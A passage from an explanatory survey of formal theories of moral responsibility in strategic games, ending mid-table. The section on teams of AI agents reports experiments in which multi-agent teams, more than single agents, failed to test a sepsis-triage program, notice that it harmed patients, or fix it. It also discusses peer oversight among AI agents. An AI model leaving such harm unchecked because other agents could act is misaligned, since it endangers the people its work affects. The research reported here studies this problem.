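The two definitions disagree about an example that comes from Shi (2023), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*. In Montana, as the law stood in 2014, the governor could grant a prisoner clemency only if a board recommended it. In Jiang and Naumov's version, the prisoner is on death row, the board and the governor both refuse clemency, and a DNA test later shows that he was innocent. Suppose that they decide at the same time. The four possible plays come out as follows:

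| Board | Governor | Prisoner | Counterfactually responsible for the result | Sees to the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| supports | grants | lives | both | neither |
| supports | refuses | dies | neither | governor |
| refuses | grants | dies | neither | board |
| refuses | refuses | dies | neither | both |

In the last row, neither party could have saved the prisoner alone, so neither is counterfactually responsible for his death. But each refusal was enough to kill him, so each party saw to it that he died, and most people would blame both. The second row is a bigger problem for the counterfactual definition. The board supports clemency and the prisoner dies only because the governor refuses. Yet the governor is not responsible under this definition, because his consent would not have saved the prisoner if the board had refused.

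Seeing to it also leaves nobody responsible in the pollution game. The fish die only if both factories pollute, so neither factory guarantees their death. The two games differ in how many agents it takes to produce the outcome. If a bad outcome takes every agent, each can prevent it but none can guarantee it. If one agent is enough, each can guarantee it, but preventing it takes all of them. *Two Forms of Responsibility in Strategic Games* gives a firing squad as an example of the second pattern. If several soldiers fire live rounds at once, each sees to the death, but none is blamable for it.

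Holding an agent responsible if either definition applies gives the same verdicts as the NESS test from the law of causation in the two-factory and clemency games. But this rule fails when there are three factories and any two can kill the fish. If all three pollute, no single factory could have saved the fish, and none guaranteed their death by itself. Under the NESS test, each factory is a cause, but under either definition only groups of two or three factories are responsible.

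### Black and Jones as a game

Frankfurt's case of Black and Jones is easy to write as a game if only Jones counts as an agent. He has two actions:

| Jones | Device | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| decides to vote for the Republican | stays idle | Republican |
| begins to favour the Democrat | takes over | Republican |

"Jones votes for the Republican" is true in both plays. Jones has no action that prevents it, so he is not blamable for it. He also does not see to it, because it was inevitable. Both definitions therefore conflict with Frankfurt's verdict and with the verdict of most survey participants who have read such stories.

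The result changes if we describe the outcome as "Jones votes for the Republican and the device stays idle". Jones could have made this false by beginning to favour the Democrat, so he is blamable for it. This matches the flicker reply, which holds that Jones could have avoided voting for the Republican *on his own*. The objections to that reply apply here too, since a mere inclination counts as an action in the table.

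The new description also proves too little. Naumov and Tao allow statements about actions as well as results, so we can always add the agent's own action. The lorry driver becomes blamable for "the vehicles collided and the lorry driver braked", since he could have made that false by not braking. Anyone with at least two options is blamable for some such statement. A defender of the flicker reply therefore needs a reason to think that the description with the idle device is the one that matters for Jones.

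We can also treat Black as an agent, who decides before the election whether to switch on the device:

| | Black switches it on | Black leaves it off |
|---|---|---|
| **Jones decides on the Republican** | Republican | Republican |
| **Jones begins to favour the Democrat** | Republican | Democrat |

In the bottom right cell, Jones votes as he is inclined. This game has the same structure as the clemency game, since a vote for the Democrat requires both players, just as saving the prisoner did. Neither Jones nor Black can guarantee that vote alone, so neither is individually blamable for the Republican vote, but the pair is, because together they could have brought about a vote for the Democrat.

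Under the other definition, Jones now does see to it that he votes for the Republican, because his decision guarantees that vote whatever Black does, and the vote is no longer inevitable. This is the verdict Frankfurt wanted. But under the same definition Black also sees to it that Jones votes for the Republican, even though his device never did anything.

A larger difficulty is that Frankfurt allowed a machine or a force of nature to take Black's place. If a natural process in Jones's brain would have changed his decision, there is no second agent, so the vote is inevitable again and Jones no longer sees to it. Jones thinks and does exactly the same in both versions, so his responsibility should not depend on whether what would have intervened is a person.

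### Whether prevention must be certain

The test requires that an agent be able to prevent an outcome whatever the others do, partly because other people's choices are not up to the agent. In the clemency game, if the governor could have saved the prisoner only with the board's help, it is natural to say that saving him was not in the governor's power. The requirement also means that two governors with the same options who make the same choice do not differ in responsibility merely because their boards voted differently.

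But few precautions are certain to work. In the model of the shooting, hiding the gun always saves the girl. Suppose we add a fourth play, however unlikely, in which the grandfather hides the gun and the boy finds it anyway. Then no action of the grandfather's guarantees her survival, so he is not blamable under the definition even if he left the loaded gun on the table. Because the definition doesn't include probabilities, it treats a precaution that almost never fails the same as one that often does.

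Under a weaker test, an agent is responsible for an outcome if a different strategy would have avoided it while the other agents' strategies stayed the same. Karimian and colleagues extend this test from single agents to coalitions. In the second row of the clemency table, the governor is responsible because the board supported clemency and his consent would have saved the prisoner. If both refuse, however, neither is responsible, because a change by either one alone would not have saved the prisoner. This is the but-for test applied to games, and it fails here in the same way as it does for the two fires.

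Karimian and colleagues also show that being able to prevent a result differs from causing it. In their example, two killers each put half a lethal dose of poison into a drink. A waiter serves it, and a guard who could have stepped in does nothing. If the waiter had not served the drink, one of the killers would have served it a moment later.

| | Caused the attempted murder | Could have prevented it, given the others' strategies |
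|---|---|---|
| the two killers together | yes | yes |
| waiter | yes | no |
| guard | no | yes |

They therefore define a combined form of responsibility that requires both, and only the pair of killers has it. This clears the innocent waiter, but also the guard, whose job was presumably to prevent such things. The weaker test seems better for judging what somebody did in the circumstances they actually faced, while the guarantee is more useful for asking what an agent could ensure before anybody acted.

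### What the definition leaves out

Neither version of the test depends on whether anybody did wrong. If the board and the governor spare the prisoner, each is "blamable" for his survival, since each could have prevented it. Jiang and Naumov avoid this by marking certain outcomes as impermissible and considering responsibility only for those. But the uncle's collision is also an impermissible outcome, even though he was obeying the law. Luke and the ten sunbathers are all counterfactually responsible for the drowning if each of them could certainly have saved the swimmer, because the game contains no duty that singles out the lifeguard.

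An agent can also be blamable without having had an acceptable alternative. Naumov and Yew compare their forced choice between Alice and Bob with a second game, which adds a neutral action that kills one of the two at random. An agent who deliberately kills Alice is blamable for her death in both games, although the agent could have avoided choosing a victim only in the second. Naumov and Yew prove that no formula about blame can express this difference, and introduce a separate notion of a dilemma for it. Keyne, who hands his wallet to the mugger, is blamable for losing it because he could have refused, however bad the consequences of refusing would have been.

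Neither form of responsibility takes intention into account. Belnap deliberately left it out of STIT logic, and Belnap and Perloff's *In the realm of agents* again keeps references to it to a minimum. This makes the logic simpler, but a man who leaves a gun out hoping a child will find it gets the same verdict as one who forgot to lock it away. Effort counts only if it succeeds, as in the high-shelf example.

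Naumov and Tao also point out that their definition requires only that the strategy existed, not that the person knew about it. One can hardly blame somebody for failing to use a strategy they did not know they had.

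## Decisions made in steps, and outcomes for which nobody or several agents are responsible

Most joint decisions take several steps, and what an agent can prevent changes from one step to the next. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, apply the counterfactual responsibility test to game trees. They hold an agent responsible for an outcome if, at some point on the path actually taken, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did.

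The phrase "at some point" makes tracing part of the definition, so Tom is responsible for his drunken punch if he could have ruled it out by staying sober. But an opportunity he would have had only if events had gone differently does not count.

### The two-person rule

Naumov and Tao's main example is the procedure for launching American Minuteman II nuclear missiles. Only the President can authorise a launch. Two officers at the launch site must then turn their keys at the same moment, and the keys are 12 feet apart so that one person cannot turn both.

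```
PRESIDENT --- refuses ------> no launch
    |
    +-------- authorises ---> OFFICERS A AND B
                                  |
                                  +--- both turn their keys ---> launch
                                  |
                                  +--- one or both refuse -----> no launch
```

*Backward induction* shows who could have prevented what. It starts at the end of the tree and works back to the beginning. For a given agent and a given result:

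1. Mark every end point that has this result.
2. Mark a decision point if the agent has an action there that leads only to marked points, whatever the others do.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to mark.

The agent can guarantee the result from every marked point and from no other.

To check whether officer A could have prevented a launch, we first mark the two end points without a launch. We then mark the officers' decision point, because A can refuse to turn the key there. Both of the President's options now lead to marked points, so we mark the President's decision point as well. Officer A could therefore have prevented a launch from the start, and so could officer B. The President could have prevented a launch by refusing to authorise it, so all three are responsible if the missiles are launched.

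No single person can guarantee a launch. At the officers' decision point, neither officer can because the other may refuse, and the President cannot because he needs both officers. So if the country is under nuclear attack and the President fails to order a retaliatory strike, nobody is counterfactually responsible for the lack of a launch. The same is true if he orders the strike and an officer refuses. Most people would hold the President responsible in the first case and the officer in the second. The seeing-to-it definition gives the same result, because each refusal guaranteed that there would be no launch.

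### Gaps, diffusion and the order of moves

A *decision mechanism* is a model of who decides what, in which order, and which outcome follows. Its *responsibility gap* is the set of outcomes for which no single agent is counterfactually responsible. (Writers on AI also use "responsibility gap" for a different problem, harm done by machines that are not fit to bear responsibility.) A mechanism has *diffusion of responsibility* if two or more agents can each be responsible for the same outcome. The launch rule has both, because two or more agents can each be counterfactually responsible for a launch, but no single agent is if the missiles are not launched.

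Changing the order of moves can create or remove outcomes for which nobody, or more than one agent, is responsible, as Jiang and Naumov show with a dance competition. Ann, Bob and Charles form a team, and each owns a red, a white and a blue costume. At the opening ceremony, a woman and a man from the team must wear the same colour. They forget to coordinate, so Ann comes in red, Bob in white and Charles in blue, and the judges disqualify them. If they chose independently, none of them could have guaranteed a match, so there is a responsibility gap, meaning that nobody is responsible for the disqualification under the test.

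Suppose instead that they choose one after another and each sees the earlier choices. A man can guarantee a match only if Ann has already chosen, and Ann can guarantee one only if at least one man has:

| When Ann chooses | Who is responsible for a disqualification |
|---|---|
| at the same time as the men | nobody |
| first | Bob and Charles |
| second | Ann and the man who chooses last |
| last | Ann |

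Any order closes the gap here, but only having Ann choose last also avoids diffusion. Traffic law uses order for a similar purpose. Jiang and Naumov (2025) point out in *Higher-Order Responsibility* that a "give way" sign determines which driver must decide in light of what the other does, and therefore who is responsible if they collide.

Having agents decide in a fixed order does not always prevent outcomes for which nobody is responsible. If the clemency board acts before the governor and refuses, the prisoner dies and nobody is counterfactually responsible, just as when they decide at the same time. A fixed order also cannot remove diffusion that already exists when agents act simultaneously. In the two-factory game, for example, each factory can still save the fish even if it has to move first.

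### Elected dictatorships

Naumov and Tao asked which mechanisms have no gap. They call an agent a *dictator* at a decision point if the agent can guarantee the outcome "Yes" from there and can also guarantee "No".

One example is a miniature US Senate with one Republican, one Democrat and the Vice President, who votes only to break a tie. If the senators disagree, the Vice President becomes a dictator and is responsible for the result. If they agree, nobody is responsible, because neither senator could have guaranteed the opposite result alone. In another example, a university dean can answer Yes or No herself or pass the question to a committee of three, which decides by secret majority vote. No committee member can guarantee either answer. The dean is a dictator at the start, so she is responsible for every result, including the committee's.

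An *elected dictatorship* is a mechanism in which every path from start to finish passes through a point where one agent is a dictator. The dictator may differ from path to path, and the agents' earlier moves may determine who it is. Naumov and Tao prove that, if every agent can see all earlier moves, a mechanism with two possible outcomes has no gap if and only if it is an elected dictatorship.

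Half of the theorem is easy. If a path contains a dictator, the dictator could have guaranteed the opposite of whatever happened. The other half says that a mechanism without a gap must have a dictator on every path. Here is the idea of the proof:

- Take any path, and find the earliest point on it where some agent can guarantee some outcome. Say that Alice can guarantee Yes.
- Nobody else can guarantee No at that point, because the two guarantees would contradict each other.
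- Suppose Alice can't guarantee No either. She could then follow her strategy for Yes while the others happen to move in such a way that she never gains the power to guarantee No.
- The result would be Yes, and nobody would ever have been able to prevent it, so there would be a gap.
- In a mechanism without a gap, Alice must therefore be able to guarantee No as well, which makes her a dictator.

In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025), Naumov and Tao similarly conclude that any mechanism free of diffusion must be an elected dictatorship. However, not every elected dictatorship is free of diffusion. If the dean could delegate to a single colleague instead of a committee, the dean and the colleague would both be responsible for the colleague's answer.

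### When only some outcomes are harmful

The theorem about gaps seems to force people to choose between accountability and shared power, partly because it requires somebody to be responsible for Yes *and* somebody to be responsible for No. If we worry only about an accidental launch, the two-person rule has no gap, since three people are responsible for every launch, and none of them is a dictator. The same is true of the two-factory game if only dead fish count as harm.

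The theorem also fails when there are more than two possible outcomes, as Naumov and Tao acknowledge. Suppose one person strikes out one of three options and another then picks from the remaining two. Whatever the result, the first person could have struck it out and the second could have picked the other option. Yet neither person could have guaranteed whichever of the three options they wanted.

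Judging a mechanism only by harmful outcomes makes sense if we know in advance which outcomes those are. Fish deaths are easy to classify as harmful, but either decision on a clemency petition can be a terrible mistake, because denying it may mean executing an innocent prisoner and granting it may mean releasing a murderer who kills again. The procedure's designers do not know which prisoners are innocent, so they may want somebody to be answerable for either decision, and then the theorem applies. A rule that requires several people to agree protects against one of these mistakes, but any one person can easily cause the other by refusing.

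### Voids or fragmentation

Some responsibility gaps disappear if agents can be responsible for a harm even when they had no guaranteed way to prevent it. Suppose three people vote by secret ballot on whether to kill a cat, and all three vote to kill it. No voter could have saved or killed the cat alone, but each could have given it a better chance by voting the other way. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) uses this example to explain *best-effort responsibility*, under which an agent is responsible for a harm if they did not take the action best suited to avoiding it. By this definition, the three polluting factories are also responsible for the death of the fish, even though any two of them would have been enough to kill them.

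*Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), by the philosophers Braham and van Hees, uses a definition of this kind. An agent is responsible for an outcome if they contributed to it under the NESS test and had an alternative that was less likely to contribute. Gaps, which the paper calls *voids*, can still occur. Suppose two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, and they go to different ones. Neither had an option with a better chance of success, so neither is responsible for the failed meeting.

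Braham and van Hees also describe a problem they call *fragmentation*, in which different people are responsible for different features of one result. A hiring committee is tied between Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chairman breaks the tie with a casting vote for Ben. Ben and Alice are social choice theorists, and Charlie is an econometrician. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the hiring of a social choice theorist but not for the hiring of a man. The member who voted for Charlie is partly responsible for the hiring of a man but not for the hiring of a social choice theorist. Only the chairman is responsible for every feature of the appointment.

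They prove that if there are at least three possible outcomes, a mechanism with no voids and no fragmentation must be a dictatorship. They would accept fragmentation over the other two. Dictatorship is unattractive and often unworkable, and a void could let managers escape blame for a disaster such as the sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*. Fragmentation also has a drawback, because people can argue endlessly about whose share of the blame is larger. But it often just reflects that people did different things, and it seems by far the least harmful of the three.

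How common voids (outcomes for which nobody is responsible) are depends on what we can reasonably expect of people. Suppose a job candidate must meet three criteria, and each of three committee members thinks the candidate fails a different one. They vote on each criterion separately, the candidate passes each by two votes to one, and they hire someone all three consider unsuitable. The philosopher Philip Pettit regarded such cases as voids. Braham and van Hees answer that any member could have voted tactically against the candidate on another criterion. Anyone who thinks committee members should vote sincerely will reject that alternative and still see a void.

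### How hard it is to check a mechanism

One can look for gaps in a small mechanism by drawing its tree. Shi showed that a computer can look for them in a reasonable time relative to the size of the tree, but the tree grows exponentially with the number of agents. Jiang and Naumov therefore studied mechanisms described by a short logical formula. In these mechanisms, each agent acts once, in a fixed order, after seeing all earlier actions.

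To confirm that such a mechanism has no gap, one must show that *for every* harmful combination of actions, *there is* an agent with an alternative action that prevents the harm *for every* way the later agents might act. Computer scientists call a problem with these three layers Π₃ (pronounced "pi three"). To rule out diffusion, one must show that *for every* harmful combination and every pair of alternative actions by two different agents, *there is* a way for later agents to act that would have defeated at least one of the alternatives. This condition has only two layers, so checking it is a Π₂ problem.

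Jiang and Naumov prove that both problems are *complete* for their classes, meaning they are as hard as any other problem in those classes. An efficient general method for either would therefore prove that P = NP, which few experts expect. Oddly, checking that a mechanism has neither gaps nor diffusion is only a Π₂ problem, so in this sense it is easier than checking for gaps alone.

These results concern the worst case, so a particular mechanism may still be easy to check. But they mean that nobody should expect a general tool that can quickly determine, from the rules of any large organisation or system of AI agents, whether somebody will always be responsible.

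### Responsibility for a gap

If nobody is responsible for a harm, somebody may still be responsible for the fact that nobody is. Shi introduced this idea, and Jiang and Naumov develop it in *Higher-Order Responsibility* for agents who each act once. In their example, a conference paper goes unreviewed. If a committee member was assigned to review it, that member is responsible. If nobody was assigned, the chair is responsible for not assigning anyone, which makes the chair *second-order* responsible for the missing review.

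Suppose three factories, A, B and C, each decide in that order whether to dump 20 kg of waste into a river, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish.

| A | B | C | Who is responsible for the dead fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| holds back | holds back | dumps | C (first order) |
| holds back | dumps | either | B (second order) |
| dumps | either | either | A (third order) |

In the first row, C could have saved the fish and is counterfactually responsible. In the second, B could not have guaranteed that the fish would live, because C might have dumped its waste anyway. But if B had held back, any harm would have been C's responsibility, so B could have prevented the gap. In the third row, A is not even second-order responsible, because if A had held back, B might still have created a gap. But by holding back, A would have ensured that B or C was responsible at the first or second order.

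Jiang and Naumov prove that with *n* agents who each act once, somebody is always responsible at order *n* or below, provided that some combination of the agents' actions would have avoided the harm. Shi had proved a more general result for games in which agents may act repeatedly, but with a far higher limit on the order. Higher orders again make the problem computationally harder, because each additional order adds two alternating quantifiers to the statement to be checked. Deciding whether somebody is always responsible at order *d* or below is Π<sub>2*d*+1</sub>-complete.

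The idea works well for the conference chair, whose job is to make sure that somebody is accountable. Shi similarly associates second-order gaps with leaders who define their managers' roles badly. The idea is less convincing for factory A, which put enough poison into the river to kill every fish in it. It would be strange to blame A mainly for obscuring the accountability of B and C. Under the seeing-to-it definition, A is also responsible, but for the better reason that its own action made the deaths certain. Somebody always has higher-order responsibility, but it may not be an accurate description of what they did wrong.

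### Peer oversight

Mohsen and Naumov's August 2026 paper treats having several responsible agents as a goal. A mechanism has *peer k-oversight* if, for every harmful outcome, at least *k* agents are counterfactually responsible. One-oversight means that there is no responsibility gap. Under two-oversight, a single faulty or malicious agent cannot cause harm if the others use their power to prevent it.

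In their example, six factories stand around three lakes and act in order from F1 to F6. Each must dump one portion of waste into one of two lakes:

| Factories | Lakes they can reach |
|---|---|
| F1 and F4 | A or B |
| F2 and F5 | B or C |
| F3 and F6 | C or A |

Four portions of waste in the same lake kill its fish, and any dead fish count as harm. If one AI agent controls all six factories, it can always spread the waste evenly, so it is responsible for any deaths. This is only one-oversight.

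The company could instead use three agents, one for each row of the table. If the first three factories put one portion in each lake, the fish cannot die, because only two of the remaining factories can reach any one lake. The fish can die only if two of the first three portions go into the same lake. Two of the last three factories can reach that lake, and different agents control them. Either agent could save the fish by choosing its other lake, so both are responsible if the fish die.

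But two agents are enough if one, Pink, controls F1, F2 and F3 and the other, Purple, controls F4, F5 and F6. Pink can put one portion in each lake, and Purple can then add at most two to any of them. If Pink doesn't do this, it can still put at most two portions in any lake, and Purple can then add one to each. So either agent can keep every lake below four portions.

Mohsen and Naumov prove that if the decisions can be divided so that at least *k* agents are responsible for every harm, they can also be divided this way among exactly *k* agents. Their proof assigns a number to each point in the process, roughly the number of separate mistakes still needed to reach disaster. A move can lower this number by at most one, and every decision point has a move that doesn't lower it. Agent 1 controls all the points numbered 1, agent 2 all the points numbered 2, and so on up to *k*. A process that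 starts at *k* or higher can reach a disaster, numbered 0, only by passing through a point controlled by each agent, and each agent could have stopped it there.

The same numbers can be used to find such a division efficiently or show that none exists. This does not contradict the Π₃ result, because the method is efficient relative to the size of the full diagram, not the size of a short formula. The diagram for six factories already has 64 end points.

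Security engineers have long used a similar principle called *separation of duty*, which requires different people to carry out the critical steps of a process. Its value depends on those people failing independently, but Mohsen and Naumov's theorem is about the number of agents, not how alike they are. If Pink and Purple are copies of the same AI model, a situation that misleads one may well mislead the other.

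### Teams of AI agents

The formal results show what agents can prevent, not what they will do. Shen, Zhu and colleagues, in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, found that a group of AI agents can act in misaligned ways even when developers have trained each agent to be safe. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) later investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*.

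In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the 100 test patients, 28 of whom had sepsis, so the agents had to choose between saving more patients and staying within the budget. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, each responsible for a part of the program. They ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models.

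Teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, 36 for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference between team and single agent, at 3 points, and the other models ranged from 12 to 17.

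Srinivasan and colleagues then used another model to read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Teams were less likely to test the program, to notice harm, and to act on harm they had noticed. The next table shows how much better various arrangements did than the plain team, averaged over the five models, and how much of the gain on the sepsis task these three behaviours statistically account for.

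| Arrangement | Gain on sepsis (points) | Share explained | Gain on news (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| single agent | 24.1 | 84% | 12.4 |
| team with group chat | 12.5* | 74% | 4.3 |
| team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% | 1.5* |
| team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% | 5.3 |
| team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 62% | 8.5 |

\* not statistically significant

The safety lead was the one programmer of the eight whom the manager put in charge of the whole system's safety. The document was the manager's statement of the safety requirements, shared with everyone. On the sepsis task, telling *every* programmer that they were personally responsible for the system's safety did not close the gap between teams and single agents. Neither did having the agents review each other's work.

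Everybody could read in the document what the system had to achieve, yet it hardly changed how often agents tested the program or noticed harm. This is evidence against the explanation that the programmers knew too little about the overall goal because the manager had given each of them only a part of the job. The document seems to have worked by making them more cautious within their own parts.

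The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is good for sepsis but weak for news. On the news task, the three behaviours explained only 16% of the single agent's advantage, which was not statistically significant, and a safety lead alone made almost no difference. Even for sepsis, the researchers assigned the team structures at random but not the behaviours, so the percentages do not prove causation. All five models come from one developer.

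Srinivasan and colleagues use "diffusion of responsibility" in the psychologists' sense, in which people act less because others could act. They note that Naumov and Tao's theorems do not predict their findings. The safety lead illustrates the difference. Every programmer in the plain team already had the tools to edit files in the shared workspace, and the lead was given permission and an order to use them on the whole system. A game tree that lists only the physically possible actions could look the same before and after the appointment, although the teams behaved very differently.

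### Whether several responsible agents are better than one

Jiang and Naumov call diffusion of responsibility undesirable because each agent may leave a problem to the others and blame them afterwards. Peer oversight requires the same condition, that several agents could each have prevented the harm. Naumov co-wrote the papers on both ideas. The two views are compatible because extra agents add protection only if they all stay careful enough.

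Suppose one inspector working alone finds 90% of dangerous faults. Two inspectors who work independently and just as carefully will together miss only 1% (0.1 × 0.1). If each relies on the other and finds only 60%, together they miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4), more than the 10% a lone inspector misses. Adding the second inspector reduces the share of missed faults only if each still finds more than about 68%.

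Diffusion also need not reduce anybody's blame. Under the counterfactual definition, factory A is responsible for the dead fish whether or not B is too, and "B could have stopped it" is no excuse. The danger is that people treat it as one. In the sepsis experiment, it helped to put one agent in charge while leaving the others able to step in. This supports assigning duties clearly, as the law does when it distinguishes Luke the lifeguard from the sunbathers, but not taking away everyone else's power to prevent harm. *Responsible Mechanism Design* (Naumov, 2026) proposes a new field of research on designing collective decisions so that individuals are accountable for them. The sepsis results suggest that such designs need tests on real agents as well as proofs.

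## What the agent knew about how to prevent the outcome

In 2017 an election for a seat on Northumberland County Council in England ended in a tie, and the candidates drew straws. Naumov and Tao model the procedure as a game. Alice holds a long and a short straw so that only the tips show. Bob pulls one and gets the seat if it is the long one.

Suppose the long straw is on the left and Bob pulls the one on the right. He could have guaranteed himself the seat by pulling the left straw, so he is counterfactually responsible for losing it. Hardly anyone would accept this verdict, because Bob had no way to know which straw was long.

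### Situations an agent cannot tell apart

Logicians model ignorance by stating which situations each agent cannot tell apart. Bob, for example, cannot tell "long straw on the left" from "long straw on the right". An agent *knows* something if it is true in every situation the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. Bob knows that one of the straws is long, but he does not know that the left one is. An agent must have the same actions available in situations it cannot tell apart, since otherwise it could distinguish them by looking at its options.

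*Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) applies this to a traffic accident. A self-driving truck has lost its brakes and is heading for a junction. A woman driving towards the same junction sees its warning lights but cannot judge its speed. She should slow down and let the truck pass if it is fast, but speed up and cross ahead of it if it is slow. The table adds a medium speed at which neither action helps.

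| | Truck is slow | Truck is medium | Truck is fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **She slows down** | collision | collision | no collision |
| **She speeds up** | no collision | collision | collision |

The truck is in fact slow, she slows down, and they collide. Whether she had a safe action, whether she knew that she had one, and whether she knew which one it was are separate matters. The answers depend on which speeds she could rule out:

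| Speeds she cannot rule out | A safe action exists | She knows that one exists | She knows which one |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow, medium, fast | yes | no | no |
| slow, fast | yes | yes | no |
| slow | yes | yes | yes |

To know *that* she can avoid the collision, she needs a safe action for each speed she cannot rule out, though the action may differ from speed to speed. To know *which* action avoids it, she needs one action that is safe at all of those speeds. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a person who knows that some password opens a locked safe but doesn't know the password.

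The original test makes the driver responsible in all three rows. Naumov and Tao would blame her only in the last. They contrast her with a self-driving car that receives the truck's exact speed by radio but slows down anyway, and is therefore blamable for the collision.

### Blame with knowledge

Their formal definition adds an initial state α (here the truck's speed) to each play:

```
(α, δ, ω) ⊩ B(C, p)   if and only if

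  1.  (α, δ, ω) ⊩ p, and
  2.  C has a joint action s such that p is false in every
      play (α', δ', ω') where C does s and where C cannot
      tell the initial state α' apart from α
```

Only what the agent knew before acting counts, so learning afterwards what would have prevented the outcome does not make the agent blameworthy. An agent can also be blameworthy without knowing that the harm occurred, as when a murderer flees before the victim dies.

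Under one of the axioms, a coalition is blamable for something only if it knew in advance that it would be blamable if that thing happened. The definition therefore excludes people who did not know but should have. Naumov and Tao had themselves pointed out that the Model Penal Code grades responsibility by what a party knew "or should have known".

For groups, the definition uses what the members would know if they pooled their knowledge. If Ann knows the first half of a safe's password and Ben knows the second, together they count as knowing how to open it, even if they have never met. Gladyshev and colleagues consider pooled knowledge too weak a basis for blame and require every member to know that the joint action would work. That seems fairer to Ann and Ben, but it also excuses two people who could easily have talked to each other.

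### Uniform strategies

When agents act more than once, the same idea applies to whole strategies. A *uniform strategy* prescribes the same action in all situations that the agent cannot tell apart. *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a king's wine. Two visitors can add poison pills of 1 and 3 grams. Two others, whom we can call West and South, can then add antidote pills of 3 and 5 grams without knowing what is already in the cup. A gram of antidote cancels a gram of poison, but an excess of 4 grams of either substance is fatal.

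| Who adds antidote | No poison | 1 g of poison | 3 g of poison | 4 g of poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | lives | lives | lives | dies |
| only West | lives | lives | lives | lives |
| only South | dies | dies | lives | lives |
| both | dies | dies | dies | dies |

All four visitors drop in their pills, and the king dies of too much antidote. West and South had a strategy they could know would save him, because he survives in every column if West adds a pill and South does not. He would also have lived if South had added a pill and West had not, but they could not have known that.

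Yazdanpanah and colleagues hold a group responsible if, at some earlier point, it had a uniform strategy that would have avoided the harm and no smaller group within it had one. But they test the strategy only from the situation the group was actually in. "Pull the left straw" is a uniform strategy for Bob, and it wins the seat from his actual situation, so he is still responsible under their definition. To excuse him, the definition must also require the strategy to succeed from every situation he cannot tell apart from the actual one. Such a strategy is called a *know-how strategy*.

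### Passing through confusion

Even this requirement can excuse too many people. Suppose Ann has to be in Edinburgh by morning and can take a night train. She knows that if she wakes at 3 a.m. she will be too drowsy to tell whether she is on the right train. If she is on the wrong one, nothing she does then will get her to Edinburgh. So at 3 a.m. no action works in both the situations she cannot tell apart, and she does not know how to reach Edinburgh. If we work backwards, she did not know how to reach it in the evening either, so by this requirement she is not responsible if she stays at home and misses her appointment.

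That is clearly wrong. In the evening she knew which train to board, and she knew that nothing she did in her confusion would stop it from arriving. Naumov and Tao discuss an abstract case of this kind and change the backward induction to deal with it. We still mark the end points that have the desired result and work back from them, but we now mark a decision point if either of these is true:

- One and the same action leads only to marked points, both from there and from every point the agent cannot tell apart from it.
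- *Every* action the agent has there leads only to marked points.

The second condition covers Ann at 3 a.m., who doesn't need to know what to do because none of her possible actions would be wrong. An agent is *epistemically responsible* for an outcome if the path to it passed through a point marked for the opposite outcome. The second condition never leads to blame for what someone did while confused, because every action at a point marked under that condition leads to another marked point. The agent can only make the mistake at a point where they knew which action to take.

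The problem does not arise for agents who remember everything they have known and done. Naumov and Tao answer that some procedures require people to set knowledge aside, as when a judge tells a jury to disregard a witness. But a juror who disregards testimony has not forgotten it, so forgetful agents such as Ann fit the definition better.

### Gaps when information is hidden

With full information, a mechanism with two outcomes has no responsibility gap exactly when it is an elected dictatorship. If Bob could see the straws' lengths before drawing, he would be a dictator and responsible for the result. When Alice hides the lengths, nobody is responsible if he loses. Presumably people draw straws because a fair lottery settles a tie without making anybody answerable for the result.

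When information is hidden, there are two kinds of dictator. An *epistemic dictator* knows how to guarantee either Yes or No, whichever they choose. A *semi-epistemic dictator* knows how to guarantee one of them and has a strategy that guarantees the other, but may not know what that strategy is. Naumov and Tao prove that there is no gap if every path contains an epistemic dictator, and that if there is no gap, every path contains at least a semi-epistemic dictator. The converse of each statement is false.

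Semi-epistemic dictators are not enough to ensure that someone is responsible. If Bob can withdraw from the contest instead of pulling a straw, he knows how to guarantee that he loses. He also has an action that would win, so he is a semi-epistemic dictator on every path. But if he pulls the short straw, nobody is responsible for his loss, because he did not know how to win.

Their example of a mechanism that has no gap, although one path lacks an epistemic dictator, is more intricate. An office procedure can have the same structure:

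- Alice sends a request to Bob or to Carol.
- Carol either approves it or rejects it. If she rejects it, the form still goes to Bob, but nothing he does has any effect.
- Bob cannot tell such a form from a live request. He can approve it, hold it until he learns whether it is live and decide then, or return it to Alice for a final decision.

Suppose Alice sends the request to Bob and he approves it. He is responsible, because he knew he could ensure a rejection by holding the form and then turning it down. But he did not know how to ensure an approval, because for all he knew Carol had already rejected the request. So he was not an epistemic dictator, and neither was anyone else on that path. On every other path, somebody knew how to bring about the opposite outcome.

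### The duty to warn

Sometimes the person who could have prevented a harm did not know how, but somebody else did. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, killed Tatiana Tarasoff, who had lost romantic interest in him. Less than two months earlier he had told his therapist at the university clinic that he intended to buy a gun and murder her. The therapist informed the campus police. Tarasoff's parents later sued the university.

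Naumov and Tao (2019), in *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games*, simplify the case to two months in which Poddar's depression might reach its peak. The table shows what happens if he attacks at the peak:

| | Peak in October | Peak in November |
|---|---|---|
| **Parents take her away in October** | lives | dies |
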